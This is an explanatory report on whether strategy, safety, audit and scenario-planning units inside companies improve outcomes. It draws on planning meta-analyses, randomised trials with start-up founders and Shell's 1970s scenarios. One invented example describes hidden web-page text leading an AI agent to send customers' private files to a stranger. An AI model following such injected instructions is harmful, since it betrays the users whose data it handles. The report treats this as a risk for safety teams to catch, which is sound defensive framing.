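# Do internal planning and safety units improve outcomes in companies building frontier technology?

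## What is an internal planning unit, and what would count as success?

An internal planning unit is a standing group inside a company whose job is to anticipate developments or dangers and to advise or rule on the company's decisions. Large companies run such groups under many names, such as strategy departments, scenario teams, risk offices and safety boards. Companies that build frontier technology, meaning technology whose hazards nobody yet knows from long experience, have them too. For example, the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have teams that test new models for dangerous abilities. These units cost money and sometimes delay products. It is hard to tell whether they improve a company's decisions or make anyone safer, largely because the worst accidents they exist to prevent would be rare even without them.

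### Three kinds of unit

The simplest way to sort these units is by what they produce. A strategy or foresight team produces work such as forecasts, scenarios, and estimates of what rivals will be able to build in two years. Its readers are mostly senior managers, and its work is useful if it changes how they see a choice.

A risk or safety team assesses particular dangers and produces safeguards against them. At a bank, the team may limit how much traders can lose in a day. At an AI company, it may test whether a model can help someone build a weapon and create a filter that blocks requests for such help.

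An assurance team checks the work of the other two. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Its established form is internal audit, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. Outside corporate governance, "internal audit" can also mean any check a company performs on itself, but this report uses only the narrower meaning. Gomez and colleagues trace the discipline back to the 1930s and call it standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. As of December 2025, they saw little evidence that assurance at AI developers extended beyond tests of particular models and security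 certificates to the way the whole company is run.

A safety team tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, while an auditor provides assurance by checking whether the team's tests would have revealed any danger and whether the results reached the people who decide. In practice, one group often does some of both. Auditors have a standard scheme for sorting out who does what, called the Three Lines Model. Its latest revision, from July 2026, is among the *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

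### Three levels of authority

Units also differ in how much power they have over decisions. A unit with advisory authority can give its opinion, but managers don't have to ask for it or follow it. Under mandatory review, a decision can't go ahead until the unit reports its findings, though the decision-maker can still go against them. A unit with a veto can stop the decision.

Any of the three kinds of unit could have any of these levels of authority, and the levels are not sharply separated. A chief executive or board can usually overrule a veto, so its strength depends heavily on who can overrule it and whether doing so leaves a record. Gomez and colleagues list release gates (checkpoints that a product must pass before launch), escalation routes and override controls among the arrangements that an internal auditor could examine at an AI company. They also note that a model's release can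 depend directly on audits of its behaviour, which gives an assurance team something close to a mandatory review. Formal rank can also be misleading, since an adviser whom the chief executive trusts may stop more launches than a safety head who has a veto but never dares to use it.

### The chain from knowledge to outcome

A planning unit affects accidents only indirectly, in five steps: the unit learns something, it tells someone who can act, the decision changes, the company's exposure to harm changes, and outcomes change. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, recommends writing out each step from a programme's inputs to its results, with the assumptions behind it. It also suggests listing all the reasons the steps might not happen. The guidance is for government programmes, but the method works well enough for companies, as an invented case shows.

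Suppose a company is three weeks from launching an AI agent that operates its customers' computers. The safety team finds that text hidden in a web page can make the agent send private files to a stranger. The team advises a three-month delay so engineers can build a filter.

The chain could have failed before the team wrote anything. If the team had tested last month's version of the agent, or considered only e-mail and not web pages, it would have had nothing to report. It could also have made the opposite mistake and asked for three months to fix a trick that works only in its own laboratory.

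A sound finding still has to reach someone with the power to change the launch date, and companies can be bad at passing on unwelcome news. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen in-depth case studies of company improvement efforts, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Development engineers at one firm had a motto that you never reveal a problem until you also have the solution. At another, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each of them hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would be discovered first. If a safety team has to report through a meeting like that, its concerns may never be heard.

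A safety team's warning may not change the chief executive's decision. She may read it and launch on schedule anyway. Or she may agree to a delay for another reason, for example because the data centre isn't ready and the launch would have slipped by three months in any case. To outsiders this looks like a success for the safety team, even though she would have made the same decision without it.

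Even a real change of decision may not reduce the danger. The engineers may spend the three months adding features and rush the filter in the last week. The filter may catch hidden text in web pages but not in documents. The company's staff may also keep using the unfiltered agent in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues point out that external assessors' current checks largely do not cover internal use of advanced models before release.

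Lower exposure does not guarantee a different outcome. Perhaps no thief would have tried the trick in the first year, and an immediate launch would have turned out just as well. Or a thief might try it and get through the filter.

Suppose each of the five links holds 80% of the time, provided that the links before it have held. The whole chain then holds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Such a team would do fairly well on each separate measure but make no difference to the outcome for about two in three dangers. Outcomes alone are not a reliable guide either. A year can pass without thefts even if one of the links has broken, and a theft doesn't prove the team useless, because there might have been five without it.

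### What would have happened otherwise

To credit the team with an outcome, we need to know what would have happened if the company hadn't had the team or had organised it differently. Evaluators call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because a company can't both have the team and not have it at the same time. It also has to be specified carefully. Without a safety team, the engineers who built the agent might have tested it for tricks themselves, because no one else would, and found the flaw a month later, or nobody might have looked. For a company that already has a team and is considering its budget or place in the hierarchy, the relevant alternative is a different team rather than no team.

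The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without the team is to compare the company before and after it set the team up. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates such designs as weak, particularly when there is only one measurement before and one after, because other factors could have caused the change. In a company building new technology, the product, the staff and the competition will often all have changed in the meantime.

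Comparisons between companies with and without a unit are subject to the selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because the two groups already differed before any unit existed. This can make a unit look better or worse than it is. A cautious board may be quick both to hire a safety team and to drop a dangerous product, and anyone who carelessly compares that company with a bolder rival will credit the team with the effects of the board's caution. But a company may also hire a safety team because its product is unusually dangerous or because it has just had an accident. In that case, the companies with teams will have the worse record even if every team is doing good.

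Schuett cites studies in which internal audit is associated with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and a decline in perceived risk. These findings are encouraging, but the association with financial performance may arise because auditors improved the finances or because prosperous, well-run firms could afford good auditors. Perceived risk can also fall without any change in the actual risk.

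According to the UK government, a statistical comparison needs plentiful, good data, a comparison group that is truly similar, and an effect large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Such comparisons are less feasible when the programme keeps changing or is hard to separate from its surroundings. Planning units at frontier companies fall short on nearly all of these conditions. There are few such companies, and a new safety team tends to arrive alongside new rules, new managers and a new product. For complicated cases like this, the government suggests theory-based methods, which gather evidence on how and why a change happened. For a planning unit, that would mean tracing what happened to a warning and checking whether it made a difference at each step.

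### Success that nobody sees

A safety team succeeds by preventing harm, and few people thank it for harms that do not happen. An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened," and they used the line as the title of their paper.

Their explanation is that when managers press for more output, workers cut back on maintenance, training and the search for root causes. Output rises at once, but the damage takes months or years to appear, and by then few people connect it with the cuts. In Repenning and Sterman's example, pressure from above yields six extra hours of production per worker per week, two from shorter breaks and less idling and four from dropping improvement work. The manager sees only the total, so he overestimates the gain in effort by a factor of three and concludes that pressure works. Companies in this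 pattern then promote the people who rescue troubled projects at the last minute, and those people favour others like themselves.

The evidence consists of interviews, observation, company records and simulation models, so it is better for explaining how the pattern arises than for measuring how common it is. It also comes from factories and product development, where neglected problems eventually surface as defects or breakdowns. A team that guards against a disaster that might happen once in several decades gets far less feedback. The mechanism suggests that managers would undervalue such a team even more, but Repenning and Sterman did not test this.

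The same lack of feedback can also protect a useless team. A group that has never found a flaw or delayed a launch can point to ten years without a disaster, just as a good one can. Serious accidents are so rare that managers who disband a unit that works, or keep funding one that doesn't, will seldom learn of their mistake from the accident record.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about planning units tend to mix up three claims: that having a unit helps, that a stronger unit helps more, and that a unit's benefits outweigh its cost and the delay it causes. Each claim needs its own evidence. A company doesn't settle any of them by showing that its team reviewed every launch last year. The UK government would class that as a finding about process (whether people carried out the plan), which it distinguishes from findings about impact and value for money.

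Whether a unit helps and whether a stronger unit helps more are separate questions, and their answers may well differ. The first requires comparing a company with the same company without the unit, and the second requires comparing different levels of authority, budget or independence. A veto lets a unit act on warnings that decision-makers might otherwise ignore. It doesn't help a team that cannot find the flaw, and it may give product managers a reason to keep awkward results away from the people who could stop them. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit function, and a captured safety team would approve what it receives even if it had a veto. But an advisory unit could also achieve nothing where the same people, given a veto, could achieve a great deal. A study that finds no effect from weak units is therefore poor evidence that giving them more power wouldn't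 help.

Judging whether a delay was worth its cost requires estimates of both the cost and the harm avoided. Say the three-month delay costs the company $30 million in lost sales, and a mass theft of customers' files would do $2 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the theft by more than 1.5 percentage points, since 1.5% of $2 billion is $30 million. If it lowers the probability by only one point, the safety team has reduced the risk, but the delay has cost more than it saved. Waiting may also be expensive in this industry because three months is most of the time between major AI model releases, which was roughly 110 days according to a 2024 figure cited by Gomez and colleagues.

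The result also depends on whose losses count. The UK government's definition of value for money includes costs and benefits to the whole population, while a company may count only what it will have to pay itself. If customers and strangers bear three quarters of the $2 billion loss, the company's share is $500 million, and the delay has to lower the probability of the theft by more than six percentage points for the company to come out ahead. A reduction of three points would justify the delay for society, but the company would have a financial reason to refuse it.

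## Do firms that plan formally perform better?

Strategy departments are the oldest kind of planning unit and should be the easiest to judge, because most large companies report their profits every year, whereas rare disasters can take decades to occur. Researchers have compared planning with performance since about 1970, and on average organisations that plan formally do somewhat better than those that don't. But the difference shrinks when the performance figures come from an independent source, and planning may not be the cause. Nearly all the studies also look at planning as an activity, not at the departments that companies set up to do it.

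### How planning departments rose and fell

Many big companies built up central planning departments in the 1960s and 1970s, as they grew into conglomerates whose headquarters could no longer follow every business closely. In the early 1970s General Electric, which made everything from light bulbs to jet engines, grouped its operations into "strategic business units". Each unit wrote a plan, and a large staff of planners reviewed them. This system became the model for other companies, though a few used their planners differently. At the oil company Shell, for example, planners wrote scenarios of possible futures.

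Formal planning went out of fashion in the 1980s. Jack Welch became General Electric's chief executive in 1981, cut the planning staff sharply and gave the work back to the managers who ran the businesses. Many other companies did the same. Welch changed much else at the same time, so General Electric's later success doesn't prove that the planners had been useless.

Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, turned the complaints about planners into a general argument in 1994. He argued that planning is analysis, which breaks a goal into steps and schedules them, while strategic thinking is synthesis, which combines experience, hunches and scraps of information into a new idea of where the company should go. He thought a planning department could work out the consequences of such an idea, but that its procedures wouldn't produce one.

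*Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013), a review of three decades of work, lists the three fallacies that Mintzberg saw in formal planning. The fallacy of predetermination is the belief that the world will stay the same, or at least change predictably, while the company carries out its plan. The fallacy of detachment is the belief that people at headquarters can make strategy from reports, without knowing the daily business. The formalisation fallacy is the belief that a set procedure can replace insight. If Mintzberg was right about all three, formal planning should do little for performance and might even harm it.

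Academic interest in planning fell at about the same time. Wolf and Floyd counted 32 articles on it in the *Strategic Management Journal* from 1980 to 1989 and only nine in the next two decades. Planning was still one of the most popular management tools among companies, although Wolf and Floyd cite a large 2006 survey in which only 11% of managers were satisfied with the results.

### The first attempts to add up the evidence

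By 1990 there were dozens of studies of planning and performance, and their results conflicted. A meta-analysis combines such studies statistically. It first converts each result into an effect size, which measures the strength of the relationship independently of the original study's units. The usual effect size here is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when planning and performance have no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with planning, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

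Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found "modest correlations" between planning and nine measures of performance. Some of the original studies had found clear benefits, while others had found no effect or small losses. Many were tiny, and one covered just 14 firms. Boyd thought the true relationship was probably stronger than the pooled figures because the studies had measured planning badly. If a questionnaire measures planning imprecisely, some heavy planners are counted as light ones and vice versa, which weakens the correlation.

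Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994) replied three years later in a paper with the same title, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*. They pointed out that Boyd had left out their own study of 113 large American manufacturers, which avoided several of the faults he complained of. Interviewers had visited each company, spent one to two hours with the person in charge of planning, and collected more than 500 items of information about how the company planned.

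Capon and colleagues also asked companies whether they regularly developed a formal corporate plan, a question on which many earlier studies relied. Seventy companies said yes and 43 said no, and the two groups did not differ significantly in return on capital. But the answers were unreliable. When the researchers judged for themselves what the companies did, they found that several of the 70 were not corporate planners. They therefore sorted the companies into five types, based on whether the plans covered strategy or only budgets, and whether headquarters added anything to its divisions' plans.

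| Type of planning | Firms | Mean return on capital, 1977–81 | Still independent in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, corporate | 24 | 12.0% | 67% |
| Strategic, divisions only | 37 | 11.2% | 70% |
| Financial, corporate | 33 | 10.5% | 39% |
| Financial, divisions only | 11 | 9.2% | 55% |
| No long-term plans | 7 | 13.2% | 29% |

Among the companies that planned, those with strategic plans earned a little over one percentage point more than those with financial plans. The companies with no long-term plans earned the most, but there were only seven of them, and their average falls to 10.4% without the most profitable one. Capon and colleagues concluded that strategic planning can improve performance but "is not a necessary condition".

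They also wrote that strategic planning appears to double a company's chance of long-term survival. In their own data, about 69% of the strategic planners were still independent in 1991, compared with 41% of all the others, which is somewhat less than double. This measure also counts a company as failing to survive if it accepted a takeover offer, even one that was generous to its shareholders.

### Studies that nobody published

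Miller and Cardinal's *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (1994) pooled 26 published studies and again found a positive effect. According to Wolf and Floyd, the individual studies' correlations between planning and profitability ranged from −0.21 to 0.71, and Miller and Cardinal attributed the variation mainly to differences in method.

All 26 of those studies were published, so publication bias is a concern. Journal editors prefer clear results, and researchers may not bother to write up a study that found no effect. When that happens, the studies a reviewer can find exaggerate the effect.

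Shea-Van Fossen, Rothstein and Korn (2006), in *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research*, tried to correct for it. They pooled 39 studies covering 5,223 firms and found that the average planner outperformed the average non-planner by 0.257 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average planner does better than about 60% of non-planners, where 50% would mean no difference.

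The correction they used, called trim and fill, starts from a plot of all the studies. *Publication Bias in Strategic Management Research* (Harrison, Banks and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. Each study is a point, placed further right the larger its effect and higher up the more precise it is. Large studies cluster near the average at the top, and small ones scatter to both sides at the bottom, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results have gone unpublished, the bottom left of the funnel will have too few points. The analyst removes the unmatched points on the right, finds the new centre, puts the points back with an invented mirror image of each on the left, and recalculates the average.

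After this correction the gap fell from 0.257 to 0.109, which puts the average planner ahead of only about 54% of non-planners. The abstract gives an interval of −0.235 to 0.242 around the corrected figure, which can't be right because its midpoint is almost zero. The lower bound is probably −0.0235, which would centre the interval on 0.109. Both versions of the interval include zero, so the corrected result is compatible with no difference between planners and non-planners.

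The correction can mislead, because a funnel can be lopsided by chance or because small studies really do differ from large ones. Harrison and colleagues applied trim and fill and two other methods to research on many supposed causes of company performance. For the sale of business units, which had 637 samples, trim and fill reduced the correlation from 0.12 to zero, but the largest tenth of the samples, which should suffer least from publication bias, still gave 0.11. Across all the topics, the three methods lowered the correlations by 0.05 on average. On the same scale, Shea-Van Fossen and colleagues found a fall of about 0.07, from roughly 0.13 to 0.05. Their corrected figure of 0.109 is therefore better treated as a sign that the original figure was fragile than as the true size of the effect.

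### When the same manager reports the plan and the results

The most detailed of these meta-analyses is more favourable to planning. In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (2019), George, Walker and Monster pooled 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.229 (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.271). They concluded that planning works and that the critics' case lacks empirical support.

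The narrow interval describes only the average. Results differ greatly between studies, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. They usually measure it with I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce. Here the statistic that adds up the differences between results was 1,021, when chance alone would have given about 86, so I² is 91.6%. The reported spread implies that the true correlation ranges from about −0.1 to 0.5 across settings and ways of measuring, and is negative in roughly one case out of ten. The average of 0.229 is therefore a poor guide to what planning will do for any one company.

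Part of the variation comes from who supplied the data. In most of the 31 studies, the same people reported, in the same survey, how their organisation planned and how well it performed. A manager who is proud of her company will tend to rate both highly, and one who is about to resign will tend to rate both poorly, so the answers correlate even if planning has no effect. This common-source bias inflates the measured link between planning and performance. Boyd worried that crude questionnaires would understate that link, and both problems can affect the same study.

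George and colleagues estimated how much such features matter with a meta-regression, which predicts the correlation that a study will report from the kind of study it is. Their starting point is a study of formal planning in private American organisations that measures effectiveness (whether the organisation achieves its goals) and takes all its data from one source. For that study the model predicts a correlation of 0.417. A study that measures financial performance instead gets 0.141 less, and one that uses more than one source of data gets a further 0.164 less:

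0.417 − 0.141 − 0.164 ≈ 0.11

Squaring the correlation of 0.11 gives about 0.012. Planning would therefore be associated with roughly 1% of the variation in performance in a study of financial results with independent data, compared with 17% in the baseline study.

This estimate is rough. The reduction for independent data is statistically significant, but the reduction for financial performance isn't. Its interval runs from −0.350 to 0.068. Without the reduction for financial performance, the predicted correlation would be 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. But for studies that use independent data and measure efficiency, the model gives a negative correlation, about −0.10. George and colleagues advise against planning in the hope of efficiency gains.

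Their two tests for publication bias also contradicted each other, with one finding none and the other a significant amount. They included only articles from established journals, and they accept that they can't rule out the bias.

Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023), in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, combined 183 samples, 84 of which no earlier meta-analysis had covered. They corrected for the kind of measurement error that had worried Boyd, and for the information researchers lose when they record planning only as a yes or no. They again found a positive relationship, which was stronger in larger firms, in manufacturing, and in more uncertain environments.

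That last result is a problem for Mintzberg's argument, because if planning depends on stable conditions, it should help least when conditions are unsettled. The result is also the most relevant one for companies building frontier technology, but it is weak evidence on its own. Hamann and colleagues warn that the effects they found depend on how a study measures planning and performance. A firm in an uncertain market may also still know roughly what could go wrong, which is less true of a company whose product is the first of its kind.

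### Why the correlation doesn't show that planning works

Even a small effect could be valuable. For a company with $10 billion of capital, one extra percentage point of return is $100 million a year, enough to pay many planners. But the studies can't establish that planning causes higher returns.

As with internal audit, the companies that plan may have been richer or better run to begin with. An invented example shows how much this selection effect can matter. Suppose 100 well-run companies earn 14% on their capital, 100 badly run ones earn 10%, and planning makes no difference to either group. If 70 of the well-run companies plan but only 30 of the badly run ones do, the planners will earn 12.8% on average and the non-planners 11.2%. Planning contributed nothing to that 1.6-point gap, yet it is larger than the one Capon and colleagues found between strategic and financial planners.

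Capon and colleagues checked whether company size, diversification, the age of the product lines or the industry could explain their results, and none did. They had no comparable control for management quality, which is harder to measure and more likely to matter. Following the companies for years afterwards helps a little, since survival in 1991 can't have caused planning a decade earlier. But a company that was well run in 1980 was probably more likely than others to be well run in 1990, so good management could still explain both the planning and the survival.

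George and colleagues refer to the "impact" of planning throughout, but they also suggest how to show one, by studying public-sector reforms that introduced planning. A researcher could compare the change in performance in organisations affected by a reform with the change over the same period in organisations that weren't. This difference-in-differences design removes any advantage the planners had from the start, provided that performance in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the reform.

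### Planning without a planning department

As Wolf and Floyd explain, researchers have usually measured how formal a company's planning is. They ask whether the company has a mission statement, what market analysis it does, whether it writes down long-term goals, and whether it keeps to a schedule. A company can do all of this without employing a full-time planner, so these measures don't show whether it has a planning unit.

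When Welch moved planning at General Electric from headquarters staff to the managers of the businesses, the company lost most of its central planners but kept making plans. A survey of formal planning might have given it the same score before and after. A company can also have a well-staffed planning department that writes plans nobody reads. *Planning and performance in teams*, a meta-analysis of 1,885 work teams, found a correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance, and in those teams the people who did the work also did the planning.

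So a chief executive can't use the correlations to decide whether to hire ten planners or have her existing managers spend a week a year on strategy. One finding by George and colleagues is slightly more relevant to who should plan. Correlations were 0.129 lower in studies that measured how widely people took part in planning than in studies that measured how formal the planning was. This suggests that broad participation is less closely tied to performance than a thorough procedure is, but it doesn't show that specialists plan better than managers.

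### Trials that taught founders to test their strategies

The best causal evidence comes from much smaller companies. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials with 759 firms, most of them young start-ups. The trials took place in Milan in 2016 and 2017, Turin in 2018 and London in 2019. Because a lottery decided which training each firm received, good managers should have been about equally common in both groups.

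Both groups got a free course with the same number of sessions, instructors and tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of a firm's business model. The Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the work, says about 80% of the content was identical. The control group could use the tools as it liked. The treatment group learned to use them as a scientist would, by setting out a theory of why the business should work, deriving predictions that could turn out false, testing them, and revising the theory.

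A London founder who sold consumer electronics theorized that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted a particular problem solved. He predicted that technical details in his advertisements were putting people off. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as the solution for specific devices and kept advertising others as ordinary products. The first group sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

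Research assistants then telephoned the firms about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. The clearest result was that training founders to test their ideas raised the probability that they would end the project by 9.8 percentage points (p = 0.001). Since 34% of all the firms stopped, this implies that roughly 39% stopped in the treatment group and 29% in the control group. Founders in the treatment group also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier. The estimated effect on the probability of stopping was positive in all four trials, though in the first it was only 3.5 points and could easily have been chance.

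The treated firms also had about €7,000 more revenue on average (p = 0.030), but this result is less reliable. Many firms had no revenue, while the most successful one took in almost €1.5 million. That firm alone adds about €3,900 to its group's average. In three of the four trials, the difference in revenue was not statistically significant.

The findings on changes of strategy are the least settled. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) describes the original Milan trial of 116 start-ups, in which training increased the number of radical changes to customers or product. A working-paper version of the 759-firm study reported fewer such changes among trained firms. In the published article, the total number of changes did not differ clearly between the groups, but trained firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly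 one radical change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues explain this by saying that a theory helps founders try their best ideas first and makes them more doubtful of every idea. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the data.

The trials also need an independent check. The entry on *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the 2024 article as a successful replication of the first trial. But three of the four original researchers also worked on the 2024 article, and its 759 firms include the 116 from the first trial.

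Giving up more often may not be a good thing either, because some of the abandoned projects might have succeeded, and nobody can observe what they would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues treat it as a benefit because founders who drop a hopeless idea save their time and money for a better one. The higher revenue suggests that the founders were not simply discouraged, but that figure is too uncertain to settle the matter.

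Still, the trials show, as the correlations can't, that a fairly short course in testing assumptions can change what people decide, including whether they go ahead at all. It did so even though it changed the founders' habits only slightly, raising their average score for scientific decision-making by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the trials tested a way of thinking, not a department. Founders who discovered that an idea was bad could drop it themselves, whereas a planner in a large company has to convince an executive who may have staked her career on the project. The trials offer no evidence on how often she would listen.

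## Do scenario and foresight teams change decisions?

Scenario planning, the best-known method of foresight teams, is partly an attempt to get executives to listen. The team gives an executive several possible futures instead of one forecast and asks how her plan would fare in each. Experiments suggest that this changes what people recommend. There is much less evidence that it changes what companies do, and most of it consists of accounts by former employees of one company, Shell.

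### How scenario planning works

Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* names Herman Kahn, a former RAND Corporation analyst, as the founder of scenario planning. Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s, and by 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) defines scenarios as coherent, credible stories about different paths into the future, rather than predictions.

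The team starts by choosing a decision to examine. Suppose that in 1972 an oil company is considering a new refinery, which will take about five years to open and fifteen to pay for itself, so the company has to think about oil demand into the late 1980s.

The team then separates what is predetermined from what is uncertain. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1970s, used a flood as an example of a predetermined event. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict the flood, because its cause has already happened. For the refinery, the size of the known oil fields is largely predetermined, while how governments will react to a shortage is uncertain.

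Next, the team builds a few internally consistent futures, commonly by combining the possible outcomes of two uncertainties. In 1970, Wack's group at Shell's French company produced four scenarios by combining large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil market. Wack later decided that such combinations were of little use by themselves, because they led to obvious and conflicting strategies. He learned more by working out which futures could not happen.

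Finally, managers test the decision against each future. The refinery might make money if demand keeps growing and lose it if demand stalls. Planners call an option robust if it does well in most of the futures and badly in none. If no option is robust, the company can look for one it can change later, such as buying the land now and ordering the equipment in two years.

Planners often don't state how likely each scenario is, so scenarios are harder to score than forecasts. A set of six scenarios also has a fair chance of including one that resembles what happens, and people tend to remember that one.

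### What Wack's team told Shell's managers

In 1965, Shell introduced a system for planning six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that the oil industry could not keep expanding as it had, and in 1971 the company began to experiment with scenarios. The first four varied factors such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge, but top managers found nothing in them to act on.

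Wack's team examined the interests of each producing country. Under the industry's assumptions, Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985 and earning more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave the oil in the ground than to bank the money and let inflation erode it. The team expected Iran's reserves to start falling in the second half of the 1970s, which would give Iran a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money.

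In September 1972, the team presented six scenarios to top management. Three of them had a supply disruption in 1975, when the producers' price agreement was due for renegotiation. The team included the other three, which described ways of avoiding a disruption, to show how unlikely that was. One of these required three "miracles", the first of which was finding enough oil in every major region. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of this for each region. If there were just three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of finding enough oil in all three would be less than 3% (0.3³).

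By 1973 the team treated the disruption as certain, with only its timing and size unknown. It told exploration and production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. It also worked out how much Shell would regret having prepared if the disruption came five or fifteen years late. In October 1973, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo and prices soared.

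The team got the direction right but the date wrong by about two years. Its forecast was more than a lucky guess among six, because in 1972 it had called the disruption the most likely outcome, and it had ruled out the alternatives before the embargo. Wack thought the 1972 set was clumsy and had far too many scenarios. He began his second 1985 article with another futurist's set of six, which he called "impenetrable".

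### Which decisions changed at Shell?

According to Wack, after top management saw the 1972 scenarios, it decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But he admits that in the following months no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" were acting on the scenarios. This shocked his team, which had thought the managers were convinced.

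Wack writes that the 1973 scenarios led Shell to prepare for a deeper recession and to decentralise further, so that each national company could respond to the oil shock in its own way. But he adds that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. A manager who cancelled a tanker that winter may therefore have been reacting to the embargo rather than the scenarios. According to the article's introduction, Shell also sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling. The article doesn't name any refinery that Shell cancelled or postponed because of the scenarios.

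Most of the other accounts also come from insiders. Shell (2013) counts 1973 as a success in a book celebrating 40 years of its scenarios. A later head of the team told EarthSky, a science news site, that the scenarios had led to good decisions, but did not say which ones. Two former Shell employees wrote in a history published by Harvard Business Review (2013) that the planners had envisioned the crises "to some extent". Historians have argued that Shell used its scenarios to warn the British government, which supports part of Wack's story but doesn't show whether they affected Shell's own investments.

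The comparison with other oil companies is weaker still. Wack shows that demand in 1984 was far outside the range an unnamed rival had forecast in 1978, but he doesn't show what Shell was expecting at the time. He also says that Shell was more decentralised than other large oil companies before the crisis, so it might have adapted faster even without scenarios. A better comparison would be between the one-third of Shell's decision centres that acted on the scenarios and the rest, but Wack doesn't make it.

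Shell's scenario team did not protect the company from later trouble. The magazine strategy+business lists costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Brent Spar affair of 1995, when public protest forced Shell to abandon its plan to sink an old oil storage buoy in the Atlantic. The surviving scenario archive in Oxford contains almost nothing on the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels until the late 1980s. An account that includes only the 1973 oil crisis makes the scenarios look better than they were, though these failures don't prove that they were useless.

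Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that Shell's later scenarios had far more impact than the early ones, even if they were less farsighted, because senior leaders had more ownership of them. Scenario planning became established only after Shell also trained people and redesigned its planning system. If this account is right, the scenario team's place in the company mattered more than the quality of its foresight.

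### Experiments on confidence and choice

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on how scenario planning affects managerial judgment and found only three, all with students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), business students estimated ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident, but the study had no control group.

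Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in a 1996 experiment that did have a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast things like the world's population over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only one of the experiments had a control group, or because the business students knew more about their subject. In the third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was framed, and the students rated their own decisions as better.

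Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops with experts who were helping American transport agencies choose investments for the next 30 years. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. Each expert then answered the original questions again. Later, everyone saw all the scenarios and votes, and they answered the questions a third time at the end of the day.

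The first workshop, at a state transport department, covered 16 investments, and the second, at an ocean port, covered 15. Participants changed 55% of their judgments at the department and 70% at the port, counting any change in recommendation or confidence. But average confidence hardly moved. At the port it went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain. Support for the investments fell at the department, from 80% of judgments to 73%, a drop that Phadnis and colleagues don't discuss.

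Some of these changes would have happened without any scenarios, because people often answer the same question differently a few days later. There was no control group to estimate how many, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. The port also used a finer confidence scale, which picks up more small changes.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because it tended to match the group's view of the investment. At the port, among judgments that changed after the first scenario, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. As in the founders' trials, random assignment makes a selection effect unlikely. But the experts had just voted on the same investments, so some may have been trying to stay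 consistent with their votes.

The experts who started out most confident changed about 36% of their judgments in each workshop, compared with averages of 56% and 71%. Part of this gap arises because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Even so, the result is discouraging for a team that has to persuade a confident chief executive.

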